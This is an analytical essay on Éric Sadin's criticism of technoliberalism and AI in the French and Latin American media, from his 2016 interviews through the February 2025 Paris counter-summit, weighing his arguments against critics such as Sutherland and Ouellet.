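# Éric Sadin's public interventions on AI in the French media

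## Who Éric Sadin is and what he means by technoliberalism

Éric Sadin is a French writer and philosopher who has criticised digital technology in books, newspaper articles, interviews and lectures for more than fifteen years. He is best known for criticising Silicon Valley and, above all, other countries' eagerness to copy it. He published a book on artificial intelligence in 2018, and in February 2025 he organised a public counter-summit in Paris to the official AI Action Summit. In *Technocritique and its limits*, an academic study of Sadin's books, Sutherland (2025) cites the researchers Henry Jones and Brian Sudlow's view that no critic of Silicon Valley is more outspoken in the French news media, or more often cited there. English-language scholars have mostly overlooked him, but he has attracted Spanish-language readers, and several of his books are available in Spanish. When Fernández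 Irusta (2026) interviewed him for the Argentine daily *La Nación*, in *Éric Sadin*, he was in Buenos Aires as the international guest of a colloquium on technology.

He came to the subject from literature and art. According to HKW's *Éric Sadin* (2019), a biography from the Berlin arts centre Haus der Kulturen der Welt, he edited *éc/artS*, a journal on artistic practice and new technologies, from 1999 to 2003, and published both poetic and theoretical texts. He also writes fiction, and the company Le Clair Obscur staged his *Softlove* in 2017, according to Donguy's *Éric Sadin, Softlove* (2018). Sources differ on his birth year. Pizarro Contreras's *La filosofía de la técnica de Éric Sadin* (2021) gives 1973, while a French defence ministry library record for Sadin's *La silicolonisation du monde* (2016) gives 1967.

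He has loose ties to universities. HKW describes him as a regular speaker at Sciences Po, the Paris political science school, with many speaking and teaching positions elsewhere. CCCB Lab's *Éric Sadin*, a profile from Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture, mentions teaching and research in various cities. Neither biography mentions a permanent chair or a research laboratory. He works as an essayist, and L'échappée, a small publisher with anarchist leanings, published most of the books discussed here.

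### How an essayist reaches the French public

A French writer without a university chair can still reach a national audience, because the media give such people space. One route is the *tribune*, a signed opinion article by an outside contributor. CCCB Lab lists *Le Monde*, *Libération*, the weekly *Les Inrockuptibles* and Germany's *Die Zeit* among the papers that regularly publish Sadin's articles. Another is the long newspaper interview, which can fill a page or two and often has a quotation from the writer as its headline. A third is France Culture, a public radio station that gives much of its schedule to ideas. In autumn 2016, its morning programme invited the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy to discuss whether algorithms govern people's lives, and its debate programme *Du grain à moudre* covered the regulation of Airbnb and Uber.

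Sadin usually appears in the media when he has a new book out. When *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* was published in October 2025, Libération (2025) gave him a long weekend interview and introduced him as a prophet of doom to some and a whistle-blower to others. Such interviews give him room to define the words he coins, but they are a weaker test of his claims because there is seldom a second expert present to dispute them. He also speaks to paying audiences at lectures and public dialogues. Tickets for CCCB's *Radical New Enlightenment to Combat the Silicolonization of the World*, an hour-long dialogue in Barcelona with the philosopher Marina Garcés, cost three euros.

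### From surveillance to technoliberalism

Sadin's first books on digital technology were about surveillance. In an early two-part interview, summarised in Multitudes' *Tous les articles par Sadin Eric*, he traced the new techniques for watching behaviour to three conditions: a sophisticated technical architecture, an unstable world in which states prized data, and a marketing science that used the traces consumers left to guess what they wanted. IHU (2020), the Brazilian institute Humanitas Unisinos, points out that *La Société de l'anticipation* followed in 2011, two years before Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American electronic spying.

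Sadin's criticism of marketing grew into his main argument. In *L'Humanité augmentée* (2013), which won a French prize for the best essay on digital matters, he wrote that people were handing over their independence of decision to lines of code. *La Vie algorithmique* (2015) described the systems behind this. By 2016 he was using the term "technoliberalism" for the economic order he thought these systems served, in which digital firms seek profit from every part of life with governments' support. Liberal economies had always looked for new markets, and Sadin argued that digital systems let them look in places where there had been nothing to sell. Sutherland quotes his claim that the data economy aims to make "every gesture, breath, and relationship an opportunity for profit".

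The process starts with sensors. Sadin told *Libération* in October 2016 that digitisation was entering a new stage, in which connected surfaces would spread to bodies, homes, vehicles, streets and workplaces. Companies used to learn about people mainly from their activity on screens, but with sensors they can also learn how people sleep, drive or move about the kitchen.

Raw measurements are worth little until they are interpreted, a process that *La Vie algorithmique* divides into four operations: gathering information, analysing it in real time, detecting significant correlations, and interpreting the result automatically. The last matters most to Sadin because the system produces a conclusion about a person without anyone examining the case. A firm can then sell guidance based on that conclusion, or sell another company the chance to give it. Sadin calls this business an "industry of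 life". Governments fund parts of it and present the whole as innovation.

His examples tend to be domestic. *La silicolonización del mundo* (Negro, 2019), a review of the Spanish edition, begins with household appliances full of sensors and with digital assistants that steer people's purchases. Suppose a bathroom scale sends its owner's weight to the manufacturer every morning. Software compares it with last month's figures and with the step count from a watch, and detects that the owner is gaining weight and moving less. An app then recommends a food supplement, and the manufacturer takes a commission if the owner buys it. After selling the scale, the company has a chance to sell the owner something every day.

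The owner in the example does not have to buy the supplement, and a company's ability to measure and recommend is far from proof that it directs anyone's life. The argument needs evidence of how often people follow such advice and whether they follow it more readily than an ordinary advertisement. Sadin seldom supplies such evidence. The critic Thibault Le Texier, whom Sutherland quotes, found Sadin "more declamatory than argumentative" and compared his work to science fiction built from non-scientific materials. Le Texier made that criticism before the 2016 book, but Sadin's argument still has this gap.

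### Silicolonisation, and the French state's part in it

Sadin uses "silicolonisation" for the way technoliberalism, as an economic order, spreads from Silicon Valley to other countries, which willingly adopt its business model and world view. In *World Siliconization*, an English extract from his 2016 book, he contrasts this with the old colonial powers, which took territory by force and met either resistance or self-interested cooperation. He argues that countries now import the Silicon Valley model themselves, a process he calls self-colonisation, because they have come to treat it as the measure of a healthy economy.

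Sadin identifies two forces behind technoliberalism. The first is its enthusiasts, who promote it: industrialists, most economists, universities, think tanks, consultants and TED speakers. The second is the political class, on the left as much as on the right, which builds it into institutions. He argues that politicians lead alongside the industrialists and understand what they are funding, and he rejects the common complaint that they fail to understand technology and trail behind it.

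His French example is La French Tech, the official label under which the state promotes start-ups. He quotes an executive of Bpifrance, the public investment bank, as saying that France must adapt to whatever Silicon Valley does, and he reports that the bank had 600 million euros for start-up support in 2012 and more by 2016. He also mocks the label's logo, a stiff red cockerel, as one that will never become the American eagle. This is the best-documented part of his case. The label, the incubators and the public money all exist, and readers can verify this without accepting his claims about the fate of human judgement. The budget figures do not show whether subsidising start-ups amounts to importing a whole view of life.

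In the same extract, Sadin observes that no industrial movement has ever relied so heavily on guesses and projections rather than proven results. This is a shrewd remark about the start-up economy, but it also applies to his own forecasts. His prediction that every surface will carry a sensor is the industry's own projection, which he presents as a threat rather than a benefit. Sutherland similarly complains that Sadin despises the rhetoric of technology companies yet is remarkably willing to take their boasts at face value.

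### The interviews of 2016

Two newspaper interviews brought this vocabulary to a wider public. The centre-left daily *Libération* published the first on 20 October 2016, under a headline in which Sadin declared "digital anarcho-liberalism" no longer tolerable. A press digest from the Fédération CGT des Sociétés d'Etudes, a trade union federation whose members include software and IT-services workers, reproduces a long extract. Sadin told the journalist Jean-Christophe Féraud that silicolonisation is the conviction that the Californian model is the horizon of the age and also a virtuous kind of capitalism. The model appears virtuous, he said, because it seems to offer everyone a place, from the visionary founder to the self-employed contractor. Behind this appearance he saw a civilisation based on turning all of life into merchandise and on organising society automatically.

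The second interview, by Pierric Marissal, appeared on 27 December 2016 in *L'Humanité*, the daily historically tied to the Communist Party. Its main claim, stated in the headline, was that the start-up is the "social-liberal consensus" of the age. The interview was timely, because France was months away from a presidential election and Marissal had written in the same paper a day earlier that many of the candidates were courting start-ups.

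The union filed both interviews in its digest under the heading "Techno-libéralisme", so others were already using Sadin's word as a category. The digest also featured the philosopher Bernard Stiegler on the social damage of "disruption", the writer Evgeny Morozov on technology billionaires and the sociologist Antonio Casilli on the unpaid labour of internet users.

Not all French audiences wanted to hear criticism of Silicon Valley. *Les larmes amères de la Silicon Valley* (Turner, 2015) describes a lecture that Fred Turner, an American historian of the region's culture, gave in Paris in December 2014. A colleague had warned him that the French public was polite but very critical. The audience objected to the lecture's pessimism, and Turner was struck by how much hope they placed in American technology while despairing of the state of France. Sadin was arguing with people like these as well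 as writing for readers who already agreed with him.

### Firms, the state and users

Sadin accuses the firms of treating private life as raw material, and in the *Libération* interview he also blames them for insecure work and the loss of people's creative capacities. In the extract, he argues that governments undermine democracy by presenting the digital economy as inevitable and urgent, which deprives citizens of the chance to decide together whether they want it. He attributes the loss of each person's own judgement to the economic model itself.

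Sadin also criticises users. Negro reports that, in Sadin's view, a feeling of omnipotence has spread since about 2010 as people have grown used to devices that adapt the world to their tastes. Sadin describes these users as enjoying the arrangement, not as dupes. They come to expect everything online to be free and lose patience with institutions that stand between them and what they want. He concludes that they can also stop. The book ends with a call not to buy certain products, a refusal that Sadin considers politically and even civilisationally important.

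Negro finds the remedy weak, an idealist's illusion that treats citizens as mere consumers. David Forest, another critic whom Sutherland cites, wrote in 2019 that Sadin leaves everyone to manage their own affairs and so drifts back towards the anti-political talk of the technology companies. The criticism has force, particularly because Sadin has just shown how much public money is involved, and one would expect an attack on subsidies to end in a demand to withdraw them. But the boycott is only part of what he recommends. Across his books he also lists acts of refusal in workplaces, schools and the law, some of them collective. Sutherland, who is otherwise hard on him, commends this insistence on concrete acts.

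### His place in technocritique

Sadin belongs to what the French call *technocritique*, the current of thought that criticises technology as a social and political force and does not treat it as a neutral tool. The engineer and philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy popularised the term in 1975 as the title of a book series, and it now covers sceptics about technological progress as far back as the eighteenth century. Within this current, Sadin draws most on Jacques Ellul, who argued in 1954 that *la technique*, the search for the most efficient method in everything, had become a self-expanding system that no one governed. Ellul, a Protestant, doubted that anybody knew what a human being essentially is. Sadin has no such religious framework and is much surer about human nature. He holds that people have a natural capacity for free judgement, which machines now threaten. Sutherland thinks this is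 Sadin's weakest point, because almost any tool looks like an obstacle when measured against perfect autonomy. Technocritics also disagree among themselves, and Regnauld (2026) devotes a chapter of *La sommation technologique* to these "troubles".

### One project or many?

Sadin writes as though the digital industry had a single purpose. Sutherland objects that the companies have competing and often cynical motives, that much of their history is accidental, and that it is hard to see a common principle in their scramble for profit and monopoly. A review in La Vie des idées (2023) of the sociologist Olivier Alexandre's fieldwork in Silicon Valley supports the point about rivalry, describing competition for staff so intense that designing a recruitment procedure becomes a form of innovation. *The Ideology of Silicon Valley by Fred Turner and Jean-Pierre Dupuy* (2019), a blog note on a special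 issue of the journal *Esprit*, concludes from an interview with Turner that the region is, surprisingly, not very ideological, though it acknowledges that the other contributors disagree.

Rivalry alone does not refute Sadin, since carmakers poach one another's engineers and still all want to sell cars. A better objection comes from the giants he lists in the *Libération* interview (Apple, Google, Facebook, Uber and Netflix). In 2016 Apple made its money mainly from selling phones, Google and Facebook from advertising, Uber from a cut of each fare and Netflix from subscriptions. All five collected data, but the idea of profiting from the smallest gesture fits the advertising companies much better than it fits Apple.

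Sadin has a partial answer. In the extract he considers the idea that each country adapts the Californian model in its own way, and he dismisses such differences as superficial because the underlying structure does not change. He could say the same of companies. Even if competitors agreed only that more data about human behaviour, interpreted automatically, is worth having, that would be enough for his argument, without any common plan. He has since applied the profit argument to generative AI, the systems that produce text or images on request. He told Libération (2025) that these robots interpret how people express themselves and choose the words likely to move them, mainly to bring about commercial transactions.

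Such an answer makes the theory more believable but also harder to test. If every difference between companies or countries is treated as a superficial local variation, no finding about any of them could count against the theory. Sadin would need to say what would qualify as an exception. It might be a digital firm that made money without recording its customers' behaviour, or a government that paid for software on other terms.

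## AI as an authority that decides, 2018 to 2022

Until 2018 Sadin wrote mainly about firms that turn daily life into a source of profit. That year he asked why people would do what the software recommends, which the profit argument does not explain. He argued that AI has acquired the standing of an expert and that people increasingly treat its conclusions as instructions. He made this case on 23 February 2018 in an article for the Argentine daily *Página/12*. His 2016 book had already compared AI to a "superego", Freud's term for the inner voice that judges and commands, and in the article Sadin (2018) wrote that AI was meant to impose its law on human affairs from the height of its authority. L'échappée published the full version, Sadin's *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle* (2018), on 19 October.

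In *Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Sadin on the software developers' website DZone, Jardinet (2019) says the book made headlines in France. *Libération* still treated the book in 2025 as the start of his criticism of AI. Sadin also explained it at length to foreign outlets, including *Página/12*, whose journalist Eduardo Febbro interviewed him in Paris in 2020.

### From description to order

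Sadin argues that the role of computers changed around 2010. They used to store, index and retrieve information, whereas newer systems assess a situation and report what is going on in it. He calls this an "alethic" power, from *aletheia*, the Greek word for truth as the reality behind appearances. In the Febbro interview, which IHU republished, he gives the everyday example of Waze, a navigation app that compares routes far faster than any driver could. The driver takes the route it picks. Sadin adds that a truth stated with such expertise calls for obedience, much as religious dogma does.

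In recruitment, where more is at stake, Sadin says that some employers already use robots that converse with applicants. The software describes each applicant in terms of qualities such as obedience, creativity and capacity for work, then recommends the best of four or five people. A recruiter can in principle hire someone else, but Sadin thinks this freedom shrinks in practice. The result arrives at once and is presented as accurate, so a recruiter who wants time to think looks inefficient. The recommendation thus works as an order. In a passage of the 2018 book that Sutherland quotes, Sadin writes that such results have "a truth value insofar as corresponding actions must then be initiated".

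Sadin distinguishes three degrees of pressure from AI systems. A coaching app only encourages, software that reviews a loan or job application prescribes, and warehouse systems coerce. He told Febbro that Amazon's employees now take their orders from signals rather than a boss, and that this reduces them to robots of flesh and bone.

This scale is useful, but Sadin gives little evidence for the step from advice to command. How often recruiters overrule a ranking presumably depends on whether their employer lets them. The ranking is not exactly a truth about the applicants either, because somebody at the company decided that obedience should count. On that reading, the employer gives the order through the software, which obscures where it came from. Sadin partly agrees, since he insists that these systems serve private interests. But by describing the software as a power that states the truth,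 he grants it the authority its sellers claim for it.

He also told Febbro that no earlier technology had the power to command, but traffic lights and factory bells had it long before AI. More recently, systems have become able to work out a separate instruction for each person from that person's data and revise it by the minute.

### The end of politics

In the February 2018 article, Sadin describes politics as the capacity to decide things in common through contradiction and deliberation, which requires time and questions whose answers are uncertain. He argues that AI removes both, because new systems arrive faster than the public can discuss them and present their results as correct answers, leaving nothing to discuss.

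For example, a town council might argue for weeks over whether to keep a nearly empty bus line that a few elderly residents depend on. If the council hands the timetable to software that maximises passengers per euro, the software drops the line without any debate. The target already determines what the buses are for, so the councillors never decide that themselves.

Sadin told Jardinet that governments intend to automate much of their work in this way, from transport and education to justice, partly because it needs fewer staff. He compares this to the dream of the Saint-Simonians, a nineteenth-century French movement that wanted to replace political struggle with a rational administration of things. He also compares it to Thomas Hobbes's Leviathan, the sovereign to whom Hobbes argued people should give up private violence in return for safety. Under Sadin's "algorithmic Leviathan", people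 give up their own reasoning for the sake of efficiency and other people's profit.

Sadin thought Emmanuel Macron's France had gone furthest. In a report on the book's Argentine edition, D'Addario (2020) quotes him warning of a "platform state", which withdraws and leaves software to regulate public activity, and mocking Macron's wish for a nation that thinks and acts like a start-up. Sadin argues that by automating in the name of efficiency, centrist governments give free-market radicals the smaller state they always wanted.

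"The end of politics" still overstates the case. Somebody chose the target for the buses, and voters can remove that person. Sadin's article ends with a call to put political action first, which would make little sense if politics were over. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that automation moves political choices into the design of systems, where the public seldom sees them made.

### The Villani report and the case against AI ethics

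While Sadin was making this argument, the French state was committing itself to AI. Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, presented a report on national AI strategy at the Collège de France at the end of March 2018. He took it to parliament on 5 April, as the Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques' *Compte rendu n° 14* (2018) records. The report inspired the government's March 2018 plan for AI. *Intelligence artificielle*, by Inserm, the national medical research institute, describes the plan as a bet on more predictive and personalised medicine.

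Medicine was the benefit of AI that Sadin most wanted to contest. He told Jardinet that systems able to diagnose can also prescribe, and that drug companies would buy keywords to have their products recommended. He criticised Yann LeCun, the French researcher who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, for citing medical advances to defend AI while keeping quiet about the techniques he designed for the company to interpret behaviour. Sadin's worry applies even if the diagnoses are good. If anything, it grows as they improve, since patients then have more reason to accept the treatments recommended with them.

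Companies and officials responded to such worries with constant appeals to ethics, which Sadin called "one of the great deceptions of our time". He objected partly because the people making these appeals could look responsible without giving up much while they kept extending the systems' powers. He also thought they had the wrong idea of freedom. In the February 2018 article, he borrowed Isaiah Berlin's term "negative liberty", meaning freedom from interference, and argued that an ethics built on it always ends up focusing on personal data and private life. An employer could protect a warehouse worker's data perfectly and still have a machine direct the worker's every movement.

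Sadin applied the same reasoning to bias. He told Jardinet that discrimination by algorithms matters, but that an unbiased system would still state truths for commercial ends. This moves past bias too quickly, because for a loan applicant it is nearly all that is at stake. She never had free judgement over the loan, because a bank employee decided. With a credit score, she loses a person to plead with but might gain a decision that ignores her surname.

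Sadin still appealed to ethics himself. In his 2015 book he wanted to measure digital systems against ethical demands, and his 2018 article lists his own principles: people should decide their actions freely, and nobody should reduce them to merchandise or to bodies that respond to signals. He complains that people debating ethics skip these principles and go straight to privacy.

The law was broader than that. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which applied from May 2018, protects people, with exceptions, against decisions that software takes alone and that seriously affect them. Its preamble mentions recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of online credit, two of Sadin's examples. He could reply that a bank escapes the rule by having an employee approve every score without reading it, and this is a real weakness. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice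 narrowed the gap by ruling, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The ruling comes close to Sadin's account of how a recommendation turns into an order, and it shows that regulators can act on the problem.

### Antihumanism and Sutherland's critique

Sadin calls AI antihumanist because he thinks its promoters assume that people are defective, since they hesitate, forget and make mistakes, and that a machine should therefore judge in their place. He sees these weaknesses as part of free judgement. In a passage D'Addario quotes, Sadin calls having to take a position at every moment a burden but also the salt of life, because it puts people's responsibility at stake. He does not think that AI resembles a human mind, and he rejects the term "artificial intelligence" as an abuse of language that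 suggests a natural right to replace human intelligence. By 2025 he had gone further and argued that generative AI changes what it means to be human.

Sutherland examines this defence of humanity sympathetically across the four books of 2013 to 2018. He credits Sadin with predicting in 2018 that chatbots would become almost the only interface between people and the world, and he thinks events have largely borne out Sadin's pessimism. But he objects to Sadin's picture of the human being, which rests on agency (the power to act), mastery (control over one's own actions) and finitude (the limits that make people human). Sutherland thinks this view leads to a kind of asceticism, in which people must keep purifying themselves of technical influences in pursuit of an ideal that nobody ever reaches.

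Sutherland also makes a more practical objection, that people acquire critical judgement by reading, studying and arguing rather than being born with it, and that all of these activities depend on techniques and tools. Sadin presents his own book as a shelter from the noise of the world, to be enjoyed through the touch of printed pages, but printing is a technology too. Sutherland warns that if Sadin relies on a human core that machines cannot reach, he may never explain why a particular activity should not be automated. That explanation matters more as AI takes over work that people once thought it could not do.

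Sadin's texts contain better answers than Sutherland allows. Sadin does not condemn every machine. In the Febbro interview he accepts that the factory automation of the 1970s at least had a good cause, because it took over dangerous and harmful jobs, and he contrasts it with replacing people who have studied for years and love their work. He also thinks that judgement has to be cultivated. Sutherland himself quotes Sadin's demands for more teaching of the humanities and for a humanism that "enjoins us to cultivate our capacities".

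Sutherland also asks how anyone inside such an all-embracing system could tell a free act from one that the system permits. Sadin's 2018 book partly answers this too, saying that people and machines move at different speeds and pursue different aims, and that this mismatch can keep the machine from running smoothly. The system is therefore less complete than his rhetoric suggests, which weakens both Sutherland's objection and some of the grounds for Sadin's alarm.

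Sadin gives no rule for deciding which tasks people may hand over. He could have built on one criterion, danger to workers, but he places a driver who follows Waze and a warehouse worker who follows a sensor on the same scale and never says where on it help becomes a loss of freedom. Sutherland is right about that, and also right that Sadin announces too many historic firsts. Phrases like "never before in history" appear so often in the books that a reader can hardly tell which break matters.

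### Isolated individuals and collective refusal

With *L'Ère de l'individu tyran* ("the age of the tyrant individual", 2020), Sadin turned from the systems to their users. The introduction to the Spanish edition, *La era del individuo tirano* (2022), begins in November 2010, when five newspapers published the WikiLeaks documents and one man with a computer seemed able to defy a superpower. Sadin argues that smartphones and social networks gave everyone a little of that sense of power, after decades of insecure work and broken promises had destroyed their trust in institutions. He says each person now claims to be the only authority, and calls the result a "totalitarianism of the multitude". In an interview with de las Heras (2022) for the Spanish magazine *Ethic*, he said that denouncing the digital giants was no longer enough, because it excused users from their share of responsibility.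 *Faire sécession* ("seceding", 2021) proposed collective refusal as a way out, with publicly funded groups organising their own affairs outside the system.

The new theme does not fit easily with the old one. In 2018 Sadin described people surrendering their judgement to machines that state the truth, but by 2020 he was describing people who believed in nobody's truth but their own. *Réflexion sur la subjectivité numérique à partir d'Éric Sadin* (Ouellet, 2023) helps to reconcile the two by remarking that the tyrant individual accepts no authority except that of technology. That seems plausible, because a recommendation fitted to someone's tastes does not feel like an order. Sadin also changed his account of the pandemic. In May 2020 he told Febbro that the virus had destroyed the myth of AI, but two years later he told de las Heras that lockdown had made life online seem normal, a judgement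 that has held up better.

Ouellet, who teaches in Montreal, accepts the diagnosis in Sadin's 2020 book but finds the 2021 remedy unconvincing. He asks how people who have already withdrawn from society could build a new one by withdrawing again. He also notes that Sadin's analysis leaves out social class, as though the new groups would form out of goodwill and never come into conflict. Sadin's own account supports this criticism. He places coercive machines mostly in workplaces such as Amazon's warehouses, while other people get a coaching app. It is hard to see why both groups would suffer from the same condition or refuse it together.

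Ouellet objects that Sadin never analyses the public power his groups would depend on. Sadin can partly answer this, since *Faire sécession* calls for taxes on financial transactions and on the profits of large companies, starting with the digital giants, and he told de las Heras that public funds should support projects in care, education and crafts. But only a government can raise such taxes. The omission is odd because Sadin had shown in 2016 how much public money went to start-ups. He wanted some of that money used for other purposes but did not explain how anyone would win the vote to redirect it.

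## From ChatGPT to the Paris counter-summit, 2022 to February 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Until then, Sadin had worried most about systems that measured people and gave them instructions. These people were often warehouse workers or job applicants with few means of objecting. Because ChatGPT could write, it unsettled journalists, translators and teachers, who had unions, professional associations and access to the newspapers. *Faire sécession* had not explained who would organise a collective refusal, but by early 2025 these professions had given Sadin part of an answer.

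### Commentary on ChatGPT

Sadin first responded as he usually did, with interviews, talks and a book. According to Alliance VITA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, he said in a video interview with the conservative daily *Le Figaro* during ChatGPT's first months that all products using AI tend to erase the separation between person and machine. Alliance VITA campaigns against abortion and euthanasia, and its politics are far from those of the CGT federation that collected his interviews in 2016. His defence of the human being appeals both to conservatives worried about human nature and to trade unionists worried about jobs.

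At the 2023 Buenos Aires book fair, Sadin warned a packed room about the risks of giving up control of our language, a theme he developed further in 2025. Página/12 (2023) described his tone as inflamed and his manner as a performer's. Ramos Castro (2024), a reviewer for the Mexican journal *Devenires*, attributes part of Sadin's growing reputation to his lectures and media appearances.

Grasset, a much larger publisher than L'échappée, brought out Sadin's *La Vie spectrale* ("spectral life") in 2023. Its subtitle refers to an era of generative AI and of the metaverse, the immersive virtual world for which Facebook's parent company had renamed itself Meta. Revista Ñ (2024) interpreted the "spectre" of the title as both a ghost, bodiless like a person who appears on a screen, and an imminent threat, in this case from expert systems applied to daily life. The pairing of generative AI with the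 metaverse dated quickly, and Sadin's announcement of the counter-summit did not mention the metaverse. As with the sensors of 2016, he had treated an industry's hopes as a forecast. The Institut français d'Argentine, a French public institution, supported the Argentine edition, *La vida espectral* (2024), even though Sadin is a critic of French technology policy.

### The announcement and the three kinds of AI

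The French government invited heads of state and technology executives to the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 for the AI Action Summit. Sadin responded with an article, which the Australian weekly Green Left published in English. He predicted "a gigantic propaganda fest, fueled by public money", which would mainly benefit the share prices of the companies attending. He argued that entrepreneurs and engineers had been judges in their own case for too long, and proposed a separate assembly where people from many occupations would describe what AI had done to their work.

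In the article he blames much of the public confusion on the term "artificial intelligence", which lumps together three kinds of system. The first optimises a technical process under human control, such as the software that helps the aviation industry save fuel. The second interprets a situation and recommends or orders a response, a form of authority he had been describing since 2018. The third, generative AI, produces sentences, images and sounds. Sadin does not object to the aviation software, but he claims that the other two kinds now dominate and together redefine what it is to be human.

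This comes close to the rule his earlier work lacked, a way of telling which tasks people may hand over. But one program can belong to all three groups. Software that finds a more economical altitude for an aircraft saves fuel and also directs the pilot. VOA's *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025) reports an even better example from the counter-summit. Sandrine Larizza of the CGT union at France Travail, the public employment service, describes generative AI that answers unemployed people's emails and fills the replies with cut-price subcontracting jobs. Such a system both writes the message and steers the reader. Sadin's categories therefore work better as questions about a particular use (does a person still decide, and whose writing has the machine replaced?) than as a way of sorting products.

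Sadin was most distressed that the summit had left out education, which "doesn't get a mention". machine.news' *Academics and industry leaders' Paris AI summit wishlists* (2025) lists five official themes, none of them education: AI that serves the public, jobs, innovation and culture, trust, and international rules. But a government document on info.gouv.fr includes more efficient and accessible educational services among the challenges selected for the summit. Four days before it opened, the education minister, Élisabeth Borne, also announced a call for tenders for an AI for teachers, along with a charter of use and training. The government treated education mostly as a place to introduce AI, while Sadin wanted to ask whether children would still bother to learn to write.

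### Testimony and charters

He gave the assembly two principles. The first was personal experience. Beforehand, he said the public needed to hear about teachers who felt robbed of their vocation as pupils used ChatGPT for homework, media groups planning to replace subeditors, and animators whose skills had taken years to acquire and were disappearing within months. The second was mobilisation. Each sector would draft a charter of minimum demands, nationally and internationally, without waiting for legislators, most of whom he considered dazzled by "digital innovation" and worn down by lobbyists. He added that people in Mexico City, Berlin and Tokyo had already asked him to support similar events.

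The charters were the more original idea because they made refusal concrete. A charter for literary translators might require publishers to disclose when a machine had produced the first draft and to pay the full rate for reworking it. Hollywood's screenwriters had already won similar terms. After a 148-day strike in 2023, their union obtained a contract that bars studios from making writers use AI and requires studios to tell writers when material they are given was generated by AI.

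But the screenwriters bargained with the whole industry through one union and could stop production. French literary translators are mostly self-employed, and a publisher who dislikes their charter can look for someone who has not signed it. Sadin spoke of preparing for a power struggle, so he knew that a text alone would not be enough, but he did not say what each profession could withhold.

### The afternoon at the Théâtre de la Concorde

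The counter-summit took place on 10 February in a theatre about 400 metres from the Grand Palais, under the title "For a humanism of our time". Sadin designed it and organised it with the Syndicat national des journalistes (SNJ), a journalists' union whose support he called decisive. His main partner there was Éric Barbier, a journalist at the regional daily *L'Est Républicain* who advises the SNJ on generative AI. Nouvel Hay's *Un contre-sommet de l'I.A* (2025), a January notice, announced about twenty speakers and reported that the organisers expected the mayor of Paris, Anne Hidalgo, and the actor Vincent Elbaz.

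On the day itself, a joint statement from the Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices (2025), an alliance of artists' and authors' groups, listed seven themes: environment, education, public services, writing, information, image and voice. Its 19 signatories included associations of literary and audiovisual translators, screenwriters, game authors, composers, photographers and sculptors. They opposed the plunder of works, insecure employment and cultural impoverishment, and promised to participate fully in the event.

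Accounts differ on how long the event lasted. Pillaudin (2025), in *Sommet IA*, a report for the art-trade paper *Le Quotidien de l'Art*, says two days, 10 and 11 February. But a caption in her own article dates it to Monday 10 February, the only date given in Outgoing's events listing, *Contre-sommet de l'IA*. The artists' statement says "this afternoon". Pillaudin probably carried over the dates of the official summit. Her figure of about thirty speakers is more believable than the twenty promised in January, since the caption for the writing panel alone names seven people.

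Neither Pillaudin nor VOA gives an audience figure for the theatre, though Pillaudin puts the official summit at around 1,500 guests. She also reports that nobody from the contemporary art world took part, although unions of sculptors and painter-illustrators had signed the statement.

VOA quotes five trade unionists and never mentions Sadin. In one sense this was a success for an event built on testimony, because the workers got the space that newspapers usually gave to him. Habib El Kettani, from an IT workers' union, said automation had been under way for about ten years and ChatGPT had reinforced it. Marie Vairon of the postal union Sud PTT said about 40 AI projects were being tested with postal workers. She said "Lucy", a conversational robot at La Banque Postale, handles some 300,000 calls a month, and she worried that generative AI would next coach the bank's advisers. Larizza accused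 France Travail of using AI to cut staff and make those who remained work faster, while serving the public less and less well.

The witnesses did not all support Sadin's account. Vairon called the results of the post office's scheduling tool "not conclusive", which sounds more like a disappointing IT project than an all-knowing system taking over human faculties. Stéphanie de Vanssay, a digital adviser at the teachers' union UNSA, said that pupils were using AI "whether we like it or not" and that schools urgently needed to explain how and why to use it. She described some teachers as worried, and others as indifferent or angrier about other priorities. Elbaz said that scripts partly written by ChatGPT were circulating, and acknowledged that he acts in films that use AI for some scenes.

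Testimony of this kind can establish that a practice exists and show how it affects a particular job, but not how common it is, especially when the organisers choose the witnesses. Sadin objected that AI companies had an interest in the answers they gave. A union defending its members' jobs has an interest too, so its claims about staffing and service shouldn't be ignored but need checking against the employer's records. VOA and Pillaudin report warnings and experiences, but neither mentions any sector adopting a charter that afternoon.

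### Should AI companies pay for the works they use?

In his announcement, Sadin also criticised the organisations that collect royalties for artists and authors, which might have expected his support. They were asking the summit to ensure fair payment for works that generative AI exploits. He found the demand legitimate at first sight, but objected that "it implicitly sanctions those very processes" that give machines creative capacities. He also rejected the reassurance that photography and cinema did not kill the older arts. He argued that people still made the work in those new disciplines, whereas generative AI takes over the making of text, images and sound.

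If a translators' association licensed ten thousand novels to an AI company, its members would receive some money for books they had already translated. But if the model then improved and publishers started using it for first drafts, the same translators would earn less on their next book. Sadin's own announcement describes such a case. Publishers give translators poor machine output and expect a publishable text for less money, and a royalty on training data would not raise that fee.

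The creators' organisations also had strong reasons for their position. SGDL, a society of French writers, appealed for fair and lasting solutions alongside ADAGP, Adami, Sacem, Scam and Spedidam, which manage rights for artists, performers and authors. SNEP's *Plus que des mots, des actes* publicised another appeal, in which 38 international organisations sought to reconcile the development of AI with copyright. Companies had already trained their models on huge numbers of existing works, and refusing money would leave authors unpaid without removing those works from the models. A demand for payment also obliges companies to disclose what they copied, which authors need to know if they want to keep their work out of the next model.

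Authors can ask for payment without committing themselves to accepting the machines, provided they really can refuse a licence. The Ministère de la Culture's *Culture et IA*, an account of the cultural weekend before the summit, puts authorisation ahead of payment and transparency. If the law instead set a flat fee that entitled companies to use everything, Sadin's objection would be right, because authors would be paid but could no longer refuse. Even a real right to refuse does little for one novelist, because companies can train their models without that novelist's books. Authors have to refuse collectively to have an effect, so the people who want payment and the people who want to stop the machines need the same organisations.

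The artists' statement condemned plunder but did not say whether payment would remedy it. The SNJ also had an interest in payment, because French law has entitled journalists since 2019 to a share of what platforms pay publishers for news.

### Hiatus and its different case against AI

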